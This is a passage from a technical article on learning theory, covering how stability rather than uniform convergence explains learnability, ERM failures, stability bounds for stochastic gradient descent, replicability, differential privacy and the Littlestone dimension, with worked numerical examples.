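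| f(h′; z′) − f(ĥ; z′) | ≤ 4L²/(λm).

This is a stability bound, and the number of coordinates does not appear in it. Since ĥ minimizes the penalized empirical risk, its expected penalized population risk is within 4L²/(λm) of the minimum.

What remains is to get back to the original problem. The penalty adds at most λ/2 to the risk of any hypothesis, and raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to at most 1 + λ. For the original loss, therefore,

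E[ F(ĥ) − F* ] ≤ λ/2 + 4(1 + λ)²/(λm).

Increasing λ makes the learner more stable but distorts the answer more. The bound is smallest when λ is proportional to 1/√m, and it then shrinks at the same rate. With 10,000 respondents and λ = 0.03, the bound is about 0.03, even for infinitely many questions. With 64 respondents it is 0.5 at best, and with 10 it is 2, which is vacuous because two points of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart.

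Uniform convergence still fails for the penalized loss. The penalty adds the same amount to the empirical and the population risk, so the two still differ by 1/2 for eⱼ. For the scaled-down hypothesis t · eⱼ they differ by t/2 at every sample size, so considering only hypotheses close to the best one does not help.

*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) uses the same example to contrast minimizing an average, which fails, with processing the examples one at a time, which succeeds.

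### Why a limit on length does not work

In the questionnaire problem, limiting the class to ‖h‖ ≤ r does not give uniform convergence, because r · eⱼ still has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of r/2. This rules out a common textbook explanation of why learning with a penalty on ‖h‖² succeeds, which is that the penalty is a convenient substitute for the limit and uniform convergence holds over the smaller class.

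No single value of r works for every population, either. If everybody answers 0 to every question, r has to shrink to 0, because otherwise ERM can return r · eⱼ. If everybody answers 1 to the first question and 0 to the rest, r has to approach 1, because every hypothesis of length r has a risk of at least (1 − r)/2. The researcher would need to know the right list to set r. With the penalty, the same λ works for both populations. In the second, the penalized learner returns exactly the right list whenever λ is below the share of respondents who answered the first question.

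### How far the answer itself is predictable

Strong convexity also limits where ĥ can be, which most learning guarantees do not. The penalized population risk is λ-strongly convex too, so a hypothesis whose penalized risk is close to the minimum must be close to the minimizer. The expected squared distance between ĥ and the minimizer is at most 8(1 + λ)²/(λ²m). For 10,000 respondents, the two bounds are as follows.

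| λ | Expected excess risk, at most | Typical distance from the penalized optimum, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.085 |

The typical distance is the square root of the expected squared distance. The λ that gives the best bound on the risk barely constrains the answer, since its distance bound of 0.97 is nearly the radius of the whole class. At λ = 0.5, two researchers with separate samples would get nearly the same list, but the list could be poor. If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√m, for example like 1/m^(1/4), both bounds go to zero, but the excess risk falls more slowly.

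### Vapnik's strict consistency

Vapnik already knew that ERM can succeed without uniform convergence, but he considered only a trivial reason for it. If one hypothesis in a class has lower loss than all the others on every possible example, ERM always returns that hypothesis, so the problem is learnable however rich the rest of the class is.

To exclude such cases, Vapnik asked for *strict consistency*. For every level c, if all hypotheses with a population risk below c are discarded, the lowest empirical risk among the rest must approach their lowest population risk. Vapnik proved that ERM is strictly consistent exactly when one-sided uniform convergence holds, which means that no hypothesis has a population risk far above its empirical risk. Uniform convergence therefore seemed necessary for ERM in all but trivial problems.

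The penalized questionnaire is a counterexample to that reading, though not to the theorem. Take λ = 1/2 and c = 0.1. The hypothesis 0.2 · eⱼ has a population risk of 0.11, so it stays in the set of hypotheses with risk at least c, but its empirical risk is 0.01 at every sample size. Strict consistency therefore fails, but ERM on the penalized loss still finds the best hypothesis. The problem is also nontrivial, because the best hypothesis depends on the population. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that strict consistency is too strong a requirement.

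### Learnable means that some stable learner exists

Unlike uniform convergence, stability covers every learnable problem. The central theorem of the 2010 paper is that a problem is learnable exactly when it has an asymptotic ERM that is stable in the replace-one sense.

A stable learner that nearly minimizes empirical risk has small expected excess risk. Stability makes the expected generalization gap small. The learner's empirical risk is close to the lowest on the sample, which is on average no higher than F*, because the best hypothesis in the class has an expected empirical risk of F*. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the stability rate plus the average amount by which the learner's empirical risk exceeds the lowest.

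For the other direction, suppose a learner A succeeds, whether or not it is stable. A new learner A′ applies A to the first √m of the m examples and ignores the rest. With 10,000 examples, A′ uses 100. It still succeeds, but converges more slowly. A′ is stable because replacing any of the 9,900 ignored examples changes nothing. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the change in loss, averaged over which example is replaced, is at most 0.01. The generalization gap of A′ is also small, because the ignored examples work as a held-out test set.

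It is less obvious that A′ should have a nearly minimal empirical risk, given that it ignores 99 per cent of the data. Here the proof uses the fact that A must succeed for *every* distribution. One of these is the distribution that picks a training example from S at random, and under it the population risk of a hypothesis is just its empirical risk on S. Now draw 10 of the 10,000 examples at random, allowing repeats, and give them to A:

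- As a sample from this artificial distribution, they lead A to a hypothesis whose empirical risk on S is close to the lowest.
- The chance that any example comes up twice is below 0.5 per cent. Without repeats, the 10 examples are also an ordinary sample from D, so the same hypothesis has a population risk close to F*.
- The other 9,990 examples are fresh for this hypothesis, so its empirical and population risks are close to each other.

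The lowest empirical risk on S is therefore close to F*. How close depends on how well A does with 10 examples, so the argument gives a useful number only when m is very large. The empirical risk of A′ is close to its population risk, which is close to F*, and F* is close to the lowest empirical risk. So A′ is an asymptotic ERM, which completes the proof.

The middle step means that in any learnable problem, the lowest empirical risk is a good estimate of the best achievable risk. In the original questionnaire problem, both are 0. This holds even if ERM fails, since a hypothesis that minimizes the empirical risk may still be a bad one.

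*Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, an earlier conference paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, proves a sharper result for exact ERM. An ERM succeeds for all distributions if and only if removing a random training example has little effect, on average, on the loss on that example. Unlike Mukherjee and colleagues' proof for classification, this proof does not rely on uniform convergence.

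### Any two of three properties imply the third

Three things can go right for a learner. Its empirical risk can be close to the lowest, its generalization gap can be small, and its population risk can be close to F*. Statisticians call the last property *consistency*. In a learnable problem the lowest empirical risk and F* are close together, so any two of these properties imply the third. Each can also occur without the others:

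| Learner | Empirical risk near the lowest | Small generalization gap | Population risk near F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the infinite questionnaire with the small added term | yes | no | no |
| A learner that always returns the same hypothesis | not in general | yes | not in general |
| The memorizing learner described below | no | no | yes |
| Penalized ERM on the questionnaire | yes | yes | yes |

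In the memorizing learner's problem, the examples are numbers between 0 and 1, a hypothesis is a finite set of numbers, and the loss is 1 if the next number falls in the set and 0 otherwise. The best hypothesis is the empty set, since its loss is always 0. The learner returns the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise returns the sample itself.

If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, repeats have probability zero, so the learner returns the sample. Its empirical risk is then 1, the worst possible, but its population risk is 0 because a fresh number almost never equals one of finitely many old ones. If some numbers have positive probability, the sample very probably either contains a repeat, in which case the learner returns the empty set, or covers only a small part of the distribution. So the learner succeeds for all distributions. But it is not stable,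 since replacing an example changes the loss on that example from 1 to 0.

This learner is contrived, but its existence proves that a successful learner need not be stable. In learnable classification problems, every successful learner also has a small gap and a nearly minimal empirical risk, so no such counterexample exists there.

A held-out test measures how often a model errs, but not whether another hypothesis in the class would do much better. If the problem is learnable and the sample is large enough, a nearly minimal training error and a small gap between training and test error together imply that no other hypothesis in the class would do much better.

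### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a stable learner exists. A developer still has to prove that their particular training program is stable, as the argument with 4L²/(λm) does for the penalized minimizer. The learner in the proof doesn't help with this, because it is stable only by leaving nearly all the data unused.

The definition of stability also matters a great deal. Suppose a learner sees tosses of a biased coin and guesses which side is more likely. Guessing the side that came up more often works well, but when the counts are nearly even, one toss can reverse the guess. One strict definition would require that, for every sample, removing any one toss barely changes the loss on that toss. On large samples, a deterministic learner can meet this requirement only by ignoring the data. A randomized learner can meet it while still using the data, because its probability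 of guessing heads can change gradually.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use randomization to describe one procedure that learns every learnable problem, though they call it completely infeasible. It searches through all randomized learners for samples of size m and picks the one with the smallest sum of two numbers. The first is the largest amount by which the learner's empirical risk ever exceeds the minimum, and the second is the largest change that replacing a single example can cause. This is in effect regularization applied to learners instead of hypotheses.

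A learning rule that is stable on average can also fail badly on rare samples. The 2010 paper constructs a problem with two good hypotheses and many bad ones, whose risk on new data is higher by 1. The bad ones can fit the sample, but they have the lowest empirical risk only if a series of fair coin tosses in the data gives exactly as many heads as tails. With 10,000 examples this happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. ERM is stable on average here, and its expected excess risk goes to zero, but the probability of complete failure shrinks only like 1/√m. In classification it would shrink exponentially. Training separately on several parts of the data and using another part to choose among the results fixes the problem.

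### ERM also fails in more ordinary problems

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) shows that ERM can fail even in classification once there are more than two labels, so the problem is not peculiar to infinite questionnaires. The following example is from Shalev-Shwartz's lecture, with a story about product recalls added here.

A warehouse holds a million products, and the manufacturer has recalled some set T of them. Each product in T carries a code that identifies the whole set, and every other product carries the label 0. There is one hypothesis for each possible set. Suppose T is empty, so all 1,000 products in a sample are labelled 0. One ERM returns the empty set, while another returns the set of all products outside the sample. Both have zero training error, but if all products are equally likely to be drawn, the second is wrong about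 at least 99.9 per cent of them.

The first ERM learns quickly because a single code reveals the whole of T. If T makes up more than 5 per cent of the distribution, 59 examples include a code with at least 95 per cent probability. The second ERM may need examples of nearly every product in the warehouse. With infinitely many products, the second ERM never succeeds but the first still does, so the problem is learnable without uniform convergence. Daniely and colleagues recommend ERMs that use few labels, such as those that predict only labels found in the sample.

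This failure depends on a huge number of labels, here 2 to the power of a million. With k labels, a bad ERM needs more samples than a good one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of k. For an image classifier with 1,000 labels, that logarithm is about 7.

Adversarially robust classification needs only two labels. A robust spam filter must correctly classify every version of a message that a spammer is permitted to produce, so its loss is 1 if it misclassifies any of them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that some classes with a VC dimension of 1, the same as the cut-offs, cannot be robustly learned if the learner has to return a hypothesis from the class.

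Their construction, retold for spam, starts with 3m spam messages that have no altered versions in common. For every choice of m messages, the class has a filter that calls everything spam except a few altered versions of those m messages. No two filters share an exception. To label two messages in all four ways, the class would need one filter that lets through only the first and another that lets through both. The first message would then be an exception of two filters, which is impossible, so the VC dimension is at most 1.

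For any one filter, the data can come from the 2m messages for which it has no exceptions, so its robust risk is 0. A learner with m examples sees at most half of these messages. Any filter it returns has exceptions for m of the 3m messages. The learner can avoid exceptions for the messages it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the others can arrive. On average, at least m/2 of the returned filter's exceptions belong to messages that can arrive, which is a quarter of the 2m. Montasser and colleagues conclude that for some choice of the data, such a learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

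The filter that calls everything spam would be perfect here, but it is not in the class. An *improper* learner may return a rule from outside the class, but is still judged against the best rule inside it. Montasser and colleagues show that, for every class with a finite VC dimension and every kind of alteration, some improper learner succeeds, although the sample size it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. They point out that earlier guarantees for robust learning all relied on uniform convergence, so those guarantees cannot cover such cases.

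The questionnaire needs about 2ᵐ coordinates to make ERM fail with m examples, an unrealistic number when m is a million. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that a number proportional to m is enough in some convex problems. The sample size that regularized learners need does not depend on the number of coordinates. Some ERMs fail in Feldman's examples, whereas *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a problem in which every hypothesis fails if its empirical risk is within about m^(−3/2) of the lowest. In every convex problem, however, some hypothesis within about m^(−1/2) of the lowest does generalize. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, these distances are a millionth and a hundredth. Minimizing the empirical risk too precisely can therefore cause failure. What happens between the two distances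 is an open question.

All these problems are artificial. They show that no general theorem can guarantee that ERM succeeds outside binary classification and regression, but not that ERM fails on data anyone has collected. The 2010 paper lists as an open question whether any well-known machine learning application is learnable without uniform convergence.

### A problem that standard mathematics cannot decide

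The stability theorem offers no test of learnability as simple as the VC dimension. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2017) showed that no number like the VC dimension can exist for learning problems in general. ZFC is the list of axioms that mathematicians usually use as the foundation for the rest of mathematics.

In this problem, the examples are numbers between 0 and 1 drawn from an unknown discrete distribution, which puts all its probability on separate points. The learner has to return a finite set that contains the next number with a probability close to the highest possible.

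If there were only as many numbers as there are fractions, this would be easy. One could arrange them in a list and return every number up to and including the last one that appears in the sample. This finite set contains the whole sample. It depends on only one sampled number, so the others serve as a test of it, and it very probably contains most of the distribution.

The numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all be put in a list. But suppose the *continuum hypothesis* is true, so that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Then the numbers can be ordered so that those before any given x can be put in a list. The learner takes x to be the sampled number that comes last in this order, then finds which of the other sampled numbers comes last in the list for x. It returns x and everything in the list up to and including that number. This set is again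 finite, contains the sample and depends on only two sampled numbers, so the same argument applies. If there are sizes in between but only finitely many, the learner needs a few more sampled numbers. If there are infinitely many, no learner succeeds. The ZFC axioms do not determine how many there are, so they do not determine whether the problem is learnable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used the same class and loss, with continuous distributions allowed, as an example of a problem that is not learnable. Under a continuous distribution every finite set has a risk of 1, so returning the sample is as good as anything else. The sample also has an empirical risk of 0, so the gap between its risk and its empirical risk is 1. If a learner has two of the three properties but not the third, the problem is not learnable. The two results are compatible because the 2010 argument applies only to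 measurable learners, and the learner built on the continuum hypothesis is not measurable under a continuous distribution. No computer could run that learner either, so the undecidability has no direct consequences for practice.

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, explains that the independence result rules out any counterpart of the VC dimension for general learning. Learnability can depend on the continuum hypothesis, but the truth of a statement such as "the class shatters some set of d points" does not, because the statement concerns only finitely many points and hypotheses at a time.

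Later work found the same independence from ZFC in problems closer to ordinary classification. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) proves it for a class of VC dimension two when the learner is deterministic and must return a member of the class, and lists earlier cases, including multiclass learning. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that learnability can also be undecidable in the computational sense, meaning that no program can determine for every class whether it is learnable. Because the stability theorem is provable in ZFC, ZFC also cannot decide whether Ben-David and colleagues' problem has a stable asymptotic ERM.

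## Gradient descent, and how much the result depends on the sample

Hardly anyone trains a large model by finding the exact minimum of a penalized average. The usual method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which improves a hypothesis a little at a time. For a spam filter that gives points to 5,000 words, the hypothesis is a list of 5,000 numbers, w. At each step the program picks a training message z at random and computes the *gradient* of the loss on it, which is the direction in which a small change to w raises that loss fastest. It then moves w a short way in the opposite direction:

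wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ · ∇f(wₜ; z).

The number αₜ is the *step size*, and m steps make one *pass* through a sample of m messages. Training a neural network works the same way but adjusts far more numbers.

A tiny change to w almost never changes which messages the filter misfiles, so the loss cannot be a plain count of errors. Developers instead use a smoother loss that also penalizes messages the filter only barely files correctly.

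Every learnable problem has a stable learner, but the program a developer runs may not be stable. For SGD, we can follow the program step by step to find out how much a single message can affect the filter. It is harder to determine whether a fresh sample would lead to the same filter, but it mostly would not.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the form of stability that most work on SGD uses. A learner has *uniform stability* γ if, for every sample S, every replacement of one example and every test example z′,

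| f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′) − f(A(S); z′) | ≤ γ.

Their own definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which changes γ by at most a factor of 2. Uniform stability allows no exceptions, so it is stricter than the replace-one stability in the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which averages over the example replaced. It is also stricter than the leave-one-out stability of ERM in classification, as Villa and colleagues explain.

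The expected generalization gap of such a learner is at most γ. But a developer has only one training sample, and gaps of +30 and −30 points on different samples would average to zero. So Bousquet and Elisseeff looked for a bound that holds with high probability.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and replace one training example. The population risk of the learned hypothesis changes by at most γ. Its empirical risk changes by at most γ through the new hypothesis, and by at most another 1/m because one of the m examples in the average is different. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + 1/m. *McDiarmid's inequality* applies to any function of m independent examples that changes by at most c when one of them changes. The chance that such a function exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

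exp(−2t² / (mc²)).

With c = 2γ + 1/m, setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ γ + (2γ + 1/m) · √( m · ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

For 10,000 messages, 95 per cent confidence and γ = 1/m, the bound is about 3.7 percentage points, which is reasonably tight. For γ = 1/√m, which is 0.01 here, the bound is 247 points, although the gap can't exceed 100. More data doesn't help when γ shrinks at this rate, because the term 2γ√m stays at 2 and keeps the bound above 240 points.

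Unfortunately, the level of stability that matters most is 1/√m, where the penalized learner of the previous section has its best guarantee. Feldman and Vondrak (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that gradient descent has the same problem. Making either learner more stable worsens its fit to the data.

### Repairing the bound

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest possible effect of each example on the gap, so it ignores useful structure. The gap is roughly an average of m terms, one for each example. Each term depends strongly on its own example and only weakly, through the learned hypothesis, on the others. Each term also averages to zero over its own example when the others are fixed, so much of the weak influence cancels.

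Feldman and Vondrak found a first way to exploit stability more fully, with a tool from privacy research. They imagine running the learner on many independent samples and selecting a run with nearly the largest gap, using a randomized selection rule that is itself stable. Stability then limits the expected gap of the selected run. If even the worst of many runs has a modest gap on average, large gaps must be rare. The extra runs exist only in the proof. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

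gap ≤ 8 · √( (2γ + 1/m) · ln(8/δ) ).

At γ = 1/√m this goes to zero, but only like 1/m^(1/4). *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), by the same two researchers, proves a bound proportional to γ instead of √γ, apart from logarithms of m. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof and removed one of the logarithms. They split the sample into halves, quarters and so on, and bound the influence of the examples at each scale. The log₂ m scales contribute about equally, so one factor of log m remains.

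In August 2026 that factor went too. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, treat all scales at once and prove, for every p ≥ 2,

( E |gap|ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/m).

Taking p = ln(1/δ) and multiplying the right-hand side by e turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The table compares the bounds at γ = 1/√m and 95 per cent confidence, using each paper's constants.

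| Bound | Size, ignoring constants and δ | Examples needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√m + 1/√m | no number is enough |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √γ + 1/√m | about 68 billion |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log m + 1/√m | about 40 billion |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ + 1/√m | about 30 million |

A held-out test needs 738 messages for the same margin. The 30 million is mostly due to the constants. Replacing both 33 and e with 1 would reduce it to about 12,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, all four bounds are vacuous.

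Better constants may be possible, but a better formula is not. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, built a learner whose gap is about γ + 1/√m with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extends this to small failure probabilities, with a learner whose gap reaches a constant fraction of

γ · ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / m )

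with probability at least δ, up to the point where the gap is as large as the loss allows. The learner sees a huge number of random features, typically exponential in m. Occasionally one of them is badly lopsided in the sample by pure luck. The learner gradually gives more weight to a feature as it becomes more lopsided, so no single example matters much, but in the end it has fitted an accident. Nobody would use such a learner. But it satisfies the definition, so any sharper guarantee for SGD has to use some fact about SGD beyond the value of γ. Both of the 2026 papers are recent preprints.

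### Two training runs that differ in one message

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) find γ for SGD in *Train faster, generalize better* by comparing two training runs. Both runs start from the same w and make the same random choices, but their samples differ in one message. Let dₜ be the distance between the two runs' values of w after t steps. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, the losses of the two filters on any message differ by at most L · dₜ, so it is enough to bound dₜ.

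Suppose first that the loss is convex and *β-smooth*, meaning that moving w by a distance t changes the gradient by at most βt. On most steps, both runs pick the same message, and the distance between the two filters does not grow as long as the step size is at most 2/β. With a single adjustable number, for example, convexity makes the slope at the higher value at least as large as the slope at the lower one, so the step subtracts at least as much from the higher value. Smoothness limits the difference between the two slopes, so the values cannot cross and end up farther apart than they started.

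With probability 1/m, the program picks the message that differs. Each run then moves by at most αₜL, possibly in opposite directions, and the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. On average, therefore,

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ E[dₜ] + 2Lαₜ/m.

Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the stability of SGD on smooth convex losses:

γ ≤ (2L²/m) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

The number of adjustable weights does not appear. The bound depends only on how much training takes place.

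With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and ten passes, the step sizes add up to 0.1m, so the bound is 0.2 whatever the sample size. For example, if the program goes through the messages in a fixed order, it uses the message that differs between the two samples ten times, and each use can add at most 0.02 to the distance between the two runs. A larger sample makes each message a smaller part of the whole, but ten passes through it also take more steps.

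The guarantee improves with more data only if the developer uses smaller steps or fewer passes. With 10,000 messages and a step size of 0.0005, ten passes give γ ≤ 0.01. Smaller steps also slow progress, so the developer needs to check how much worse the filter becomes. Suppose the developer keeps the average of all the w's from the run, which halves the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, and the best filter lies within distance 1 of the starting point. The standard convergence bound for SGD then gives the following guarantees.

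| Step size | Stability bound | Excess empirical risk, at most | Expected excess population risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The smaller steps worsen the fit by about half a point and improve the overall guarantee by nine points. This result is useful because it applies to an algorithm people use in practice and covers several passes over the same data, whereas older analyses of SGD allowed only one. But the guarantee is for the average over samples. For a single sample of 10,000, the best high-probability bounds are still vacuous at this level of stability.

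A penalty on length also helps here, because it makes the loss strongly convex, so each step on a shared message brings the two runs closer together. For a constant step size of at most 1/β, Hardt and colleagues get γ ≤ 2L²/(λm) however long training lasts, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the penalized loss. The smoothness condition excludes some convex problems, including the questionnaire, whose loss has a kink where the distance is zero. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists later work that covers losses with kinks.

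### Non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so two training runs that follow the same rule can move apart, like balls rolling down opposite sides of a ridge. For a β-smooth loss, a step of size α on a message they share can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. With β = 10 and α = 0.01, that factor is 1.1, so the bound allows the distance to grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps.

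Hardt and colleagues limit this growth in two ways. They let the step size shrink like c/t, so that late steps are tiny. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the odd message comes up. The chance that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/m. After that, the factors multiply to about (T/t₀)^(βc). For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

γ ≤ t₀/m + 2L²/(β(m − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

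A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best choice of t₀, the bound becomes

γ ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(m − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

The bound depends heavily on βc. With 10,000 examples, ten passes, L = 1 and β = 10, it is 0.03 when c = 0.1 and 4.1 when c = 1. When c = 1, halving the bound with the number of passes fixed takes about 2,000 times as much data.

The steps of 0.1/t that give this good value add up to only 1.2 over the whole run of 100,000 steps, about the same as 120 steps of size 0.01. Ten passes at a constant 0.01 add up to 1,000. So the theorem guarantees stability mainly for training that barely moves the weights, and few people train networks this way. The paper's advice to "train faster" fits this analysis, which also explains why some common techniques may help. *Weight decay* shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which lowers the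 effective β. *Dropout* ignores a random part of each gradient, which lowers the effective L. But for a large network the bound is vacuous, and reducing it does not necessarily produce a guarantee.

The best recent results allow larger steps by assuming more about the network or the loss. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) considers networks in which multiplying the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a power of c. Rescaling all the weights of such a classifier doesn't change its answers, so only the direction of the weights matters. Under the paper's conditions, steps of order 1/√t can change that direction only about as much as steps of order 1/t would. Over 100,000 steps, step sizes of 0.1/√t add up to about 63, compared with 1.2 for 0.1/t. In the paper's experiment with a standard image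 classifier, training was also faster and reached higher accuracy with steps of order 1/√t than with steps of order 1/t.

One of their assumptions is that the labels are noisy and the training loss never falls below half the lowest population loss that any weights can achieve. This is a serious restriction because many large networks fit all their training labels perfectly, which violates it.

Other work allows constant step sizes under the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Ma and colleagues consider that condition restrictive as well. Without any such condition, the growth factor returns, as *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) finds for training spread over several machines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, suggests that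 uniform stability may be too strong a condition for large non-convex models, since it has to hold for every sample and every test example.

### Would a fresh sample give the same filter?

Even a small γ limits only the effect of replacing one message, and a fresh sample replaces all m of them. Replacing them one at a time gives a bound of mγ on the total change in the loss, which is 100 for the step size of 0.0005. Because the loss always lies between 0 and 1, uniform stability puts no useful limit on how much a fresh sample could change it.

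In 2022 Russell Impagliazzo, Rex Lei, Toniann Pitassi and Jessica Sorrell defined the property one would want, in *Reproducibility in Learning*. Let r be the learner's random seed, which determines all its random choices. A learner is *ρ-replicable* if, for every distribution,

P( A(S; r) = A(S′; r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples and both runs use the same r. This is output stability with a shared seed.

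A small example shows the purpose of the seed. Two teams want to publish the share of spam in their mail, and each has 10,000 messages. Their estimates typically differ by about half a percentage point, so they almost never match exactly. Rounding to a fixed grid with intervals of 10 points usually makes them match. But if the true share lies on the boundary between two intervals, the rounded estimates differ about half the time, however much mail the teams collect. If both teams shift the grid by the same random amount, chosen in advance, the probability that a boundary falls between their estimates is at most 6 per cent. The rounding adds an error of up to 5 points.

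The trick is harder with 5,000 weights, because no boundary can fall between the two runs' estimates of any weight. It also requires the two runs to end close together. Strong convexity can guarantee that, as it did for the questionnaire with a large λ, but the analysis of non-convex SGD does not.

### Privacy and the Littlestone dimension

For classification, there is an exact description of the problems that have replicable learners, and it came from research on privacy. A randomized learner is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of hypotheses,

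P( A(S) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(S′) ∈ E ) + δ.

Someone who sees the learned filter can then infer very little about whether a particular message was in the training data. Privacy is also a form of stability. Feldman and Vondrak note that, with δ = 0, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any message by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1.

The relevant measure of a class is its *Littlestone dimension*, which is defined by a game. An opponent shows the learner one message at a time, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then reveals the label. The opponent may choose any messages and labels, as long as some hypothesis in the class fits all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best deterministic learner.

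For cut-offs, the opponent can use binary search. Suppose there are 1,048,575 possible scores. The opponent shows the middle one and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. Half of the possible cut-offs are still consistent with that label, so the opponent repeats this with the middle of the remaining range. This forces 20 mistakes. On an infinite line the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

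Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that a class with a differentially private learner must have a finite Littlestone dimension. Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020. They construct a learner that returns a particular good hypothesis with a small but fixed probability, run it on many separate samples, and use a private vote to select a hypothesis that recurs. *Stability Is Stable* (Bun and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn private learners into replicable ones and vice versa. For yes-or-no classification, a class has a finite Littlestone dimension exactly when it has a private learner, and exactly when it has a replicable one. This equivalence requires the privacy parameter δ to shrink quickly as the sample grows.

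The equivalence concerns the number of examples and ignores computing time. The 2023 paper also describes problems that are easy to solve privately but that no efficient program can solve replicably if public-key cryptography is secure. A finite Littlestone dimension does not mean that the required sample is small. The number of examples needed in the 2020 proof grows doubly exponentially with the dimension, though later work reduced this to a polynomial.

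### Cut-offs have no output-stable learner

Cut-offs on an infinite line are learnable, but by the equivalence they have no replicable learner, and it is possible to see why directly.

Suppose a learner uses m messages and, for now, makes no random choices. *Ramsey's theorem* is a result about patterns that every large enough structure must contain. It guarantees an infinite set of scores within which the learner's prediction for a new message depends only on the labels in the sample and on how many sampled scores lie below the new one. Outside that set, the prediction could depend on the sampled scores in a very complicated way.

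Suppose we choose a very large number of scores from this set, make them equally likely, and put the correct cut-off in the middle. The m sampled scores divide the others into m + 1 stretches, and the learned filter treats all unsampled messages within a stretch alike. If it has a low error rate, it must deliver most low-scoring mail and block most high-scoring mail, so it must switch from delivering to blocking, and it can do so only at a sampled score.

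A fresh sample almost certainly contains neither that score nor its neighbours, so they all lie in a single stretch for the second filter, which treats the neighbours alike. The two filters are therefore different. Making random choices does not help the learner if its seed has a fixed number of bits, because Ramsey's theorem can be applied to all the seeds at once. Alon and colleagues used the same theorem to prove limits on private learners, where the randomness needs more care.

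Rounding the cut-off to a shared random grid fails for a related reason. For any grid the learner picks in advance, there is a distribution whose scores differ only on a finer scale. A grid with steps of 0.1 works well if scores spread evenly from 0 to 90, but it is far too coarse if all the mail scores between 7 and 7.001.

This matters less in practice than it sounds. Computers store scores with finite precision, commonly 64 bits, which makes the Littlestone dimension 64. The lower bound that Alon and colleagues proved on the number of examples grows very slowly with the number of possible scores. It depends on how many times one must take logarithms of that number before the result drops below 1, which is 5 times for 2 to the power of 64. Two cut-off filters with low error rates also disagree on very little of the mail they were trained for, even if they are never identical, so most users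 of a single cut-off don't need exact replicability.

### Training runs with equal test scores

Differences between training runs can be large with neural networks. The best-known evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the accuracies was about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images, but more than two points on heavily pixelated versions, which served as a *stress test*. Similarly, models that detected eye disease had similar test scores but performed differently on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

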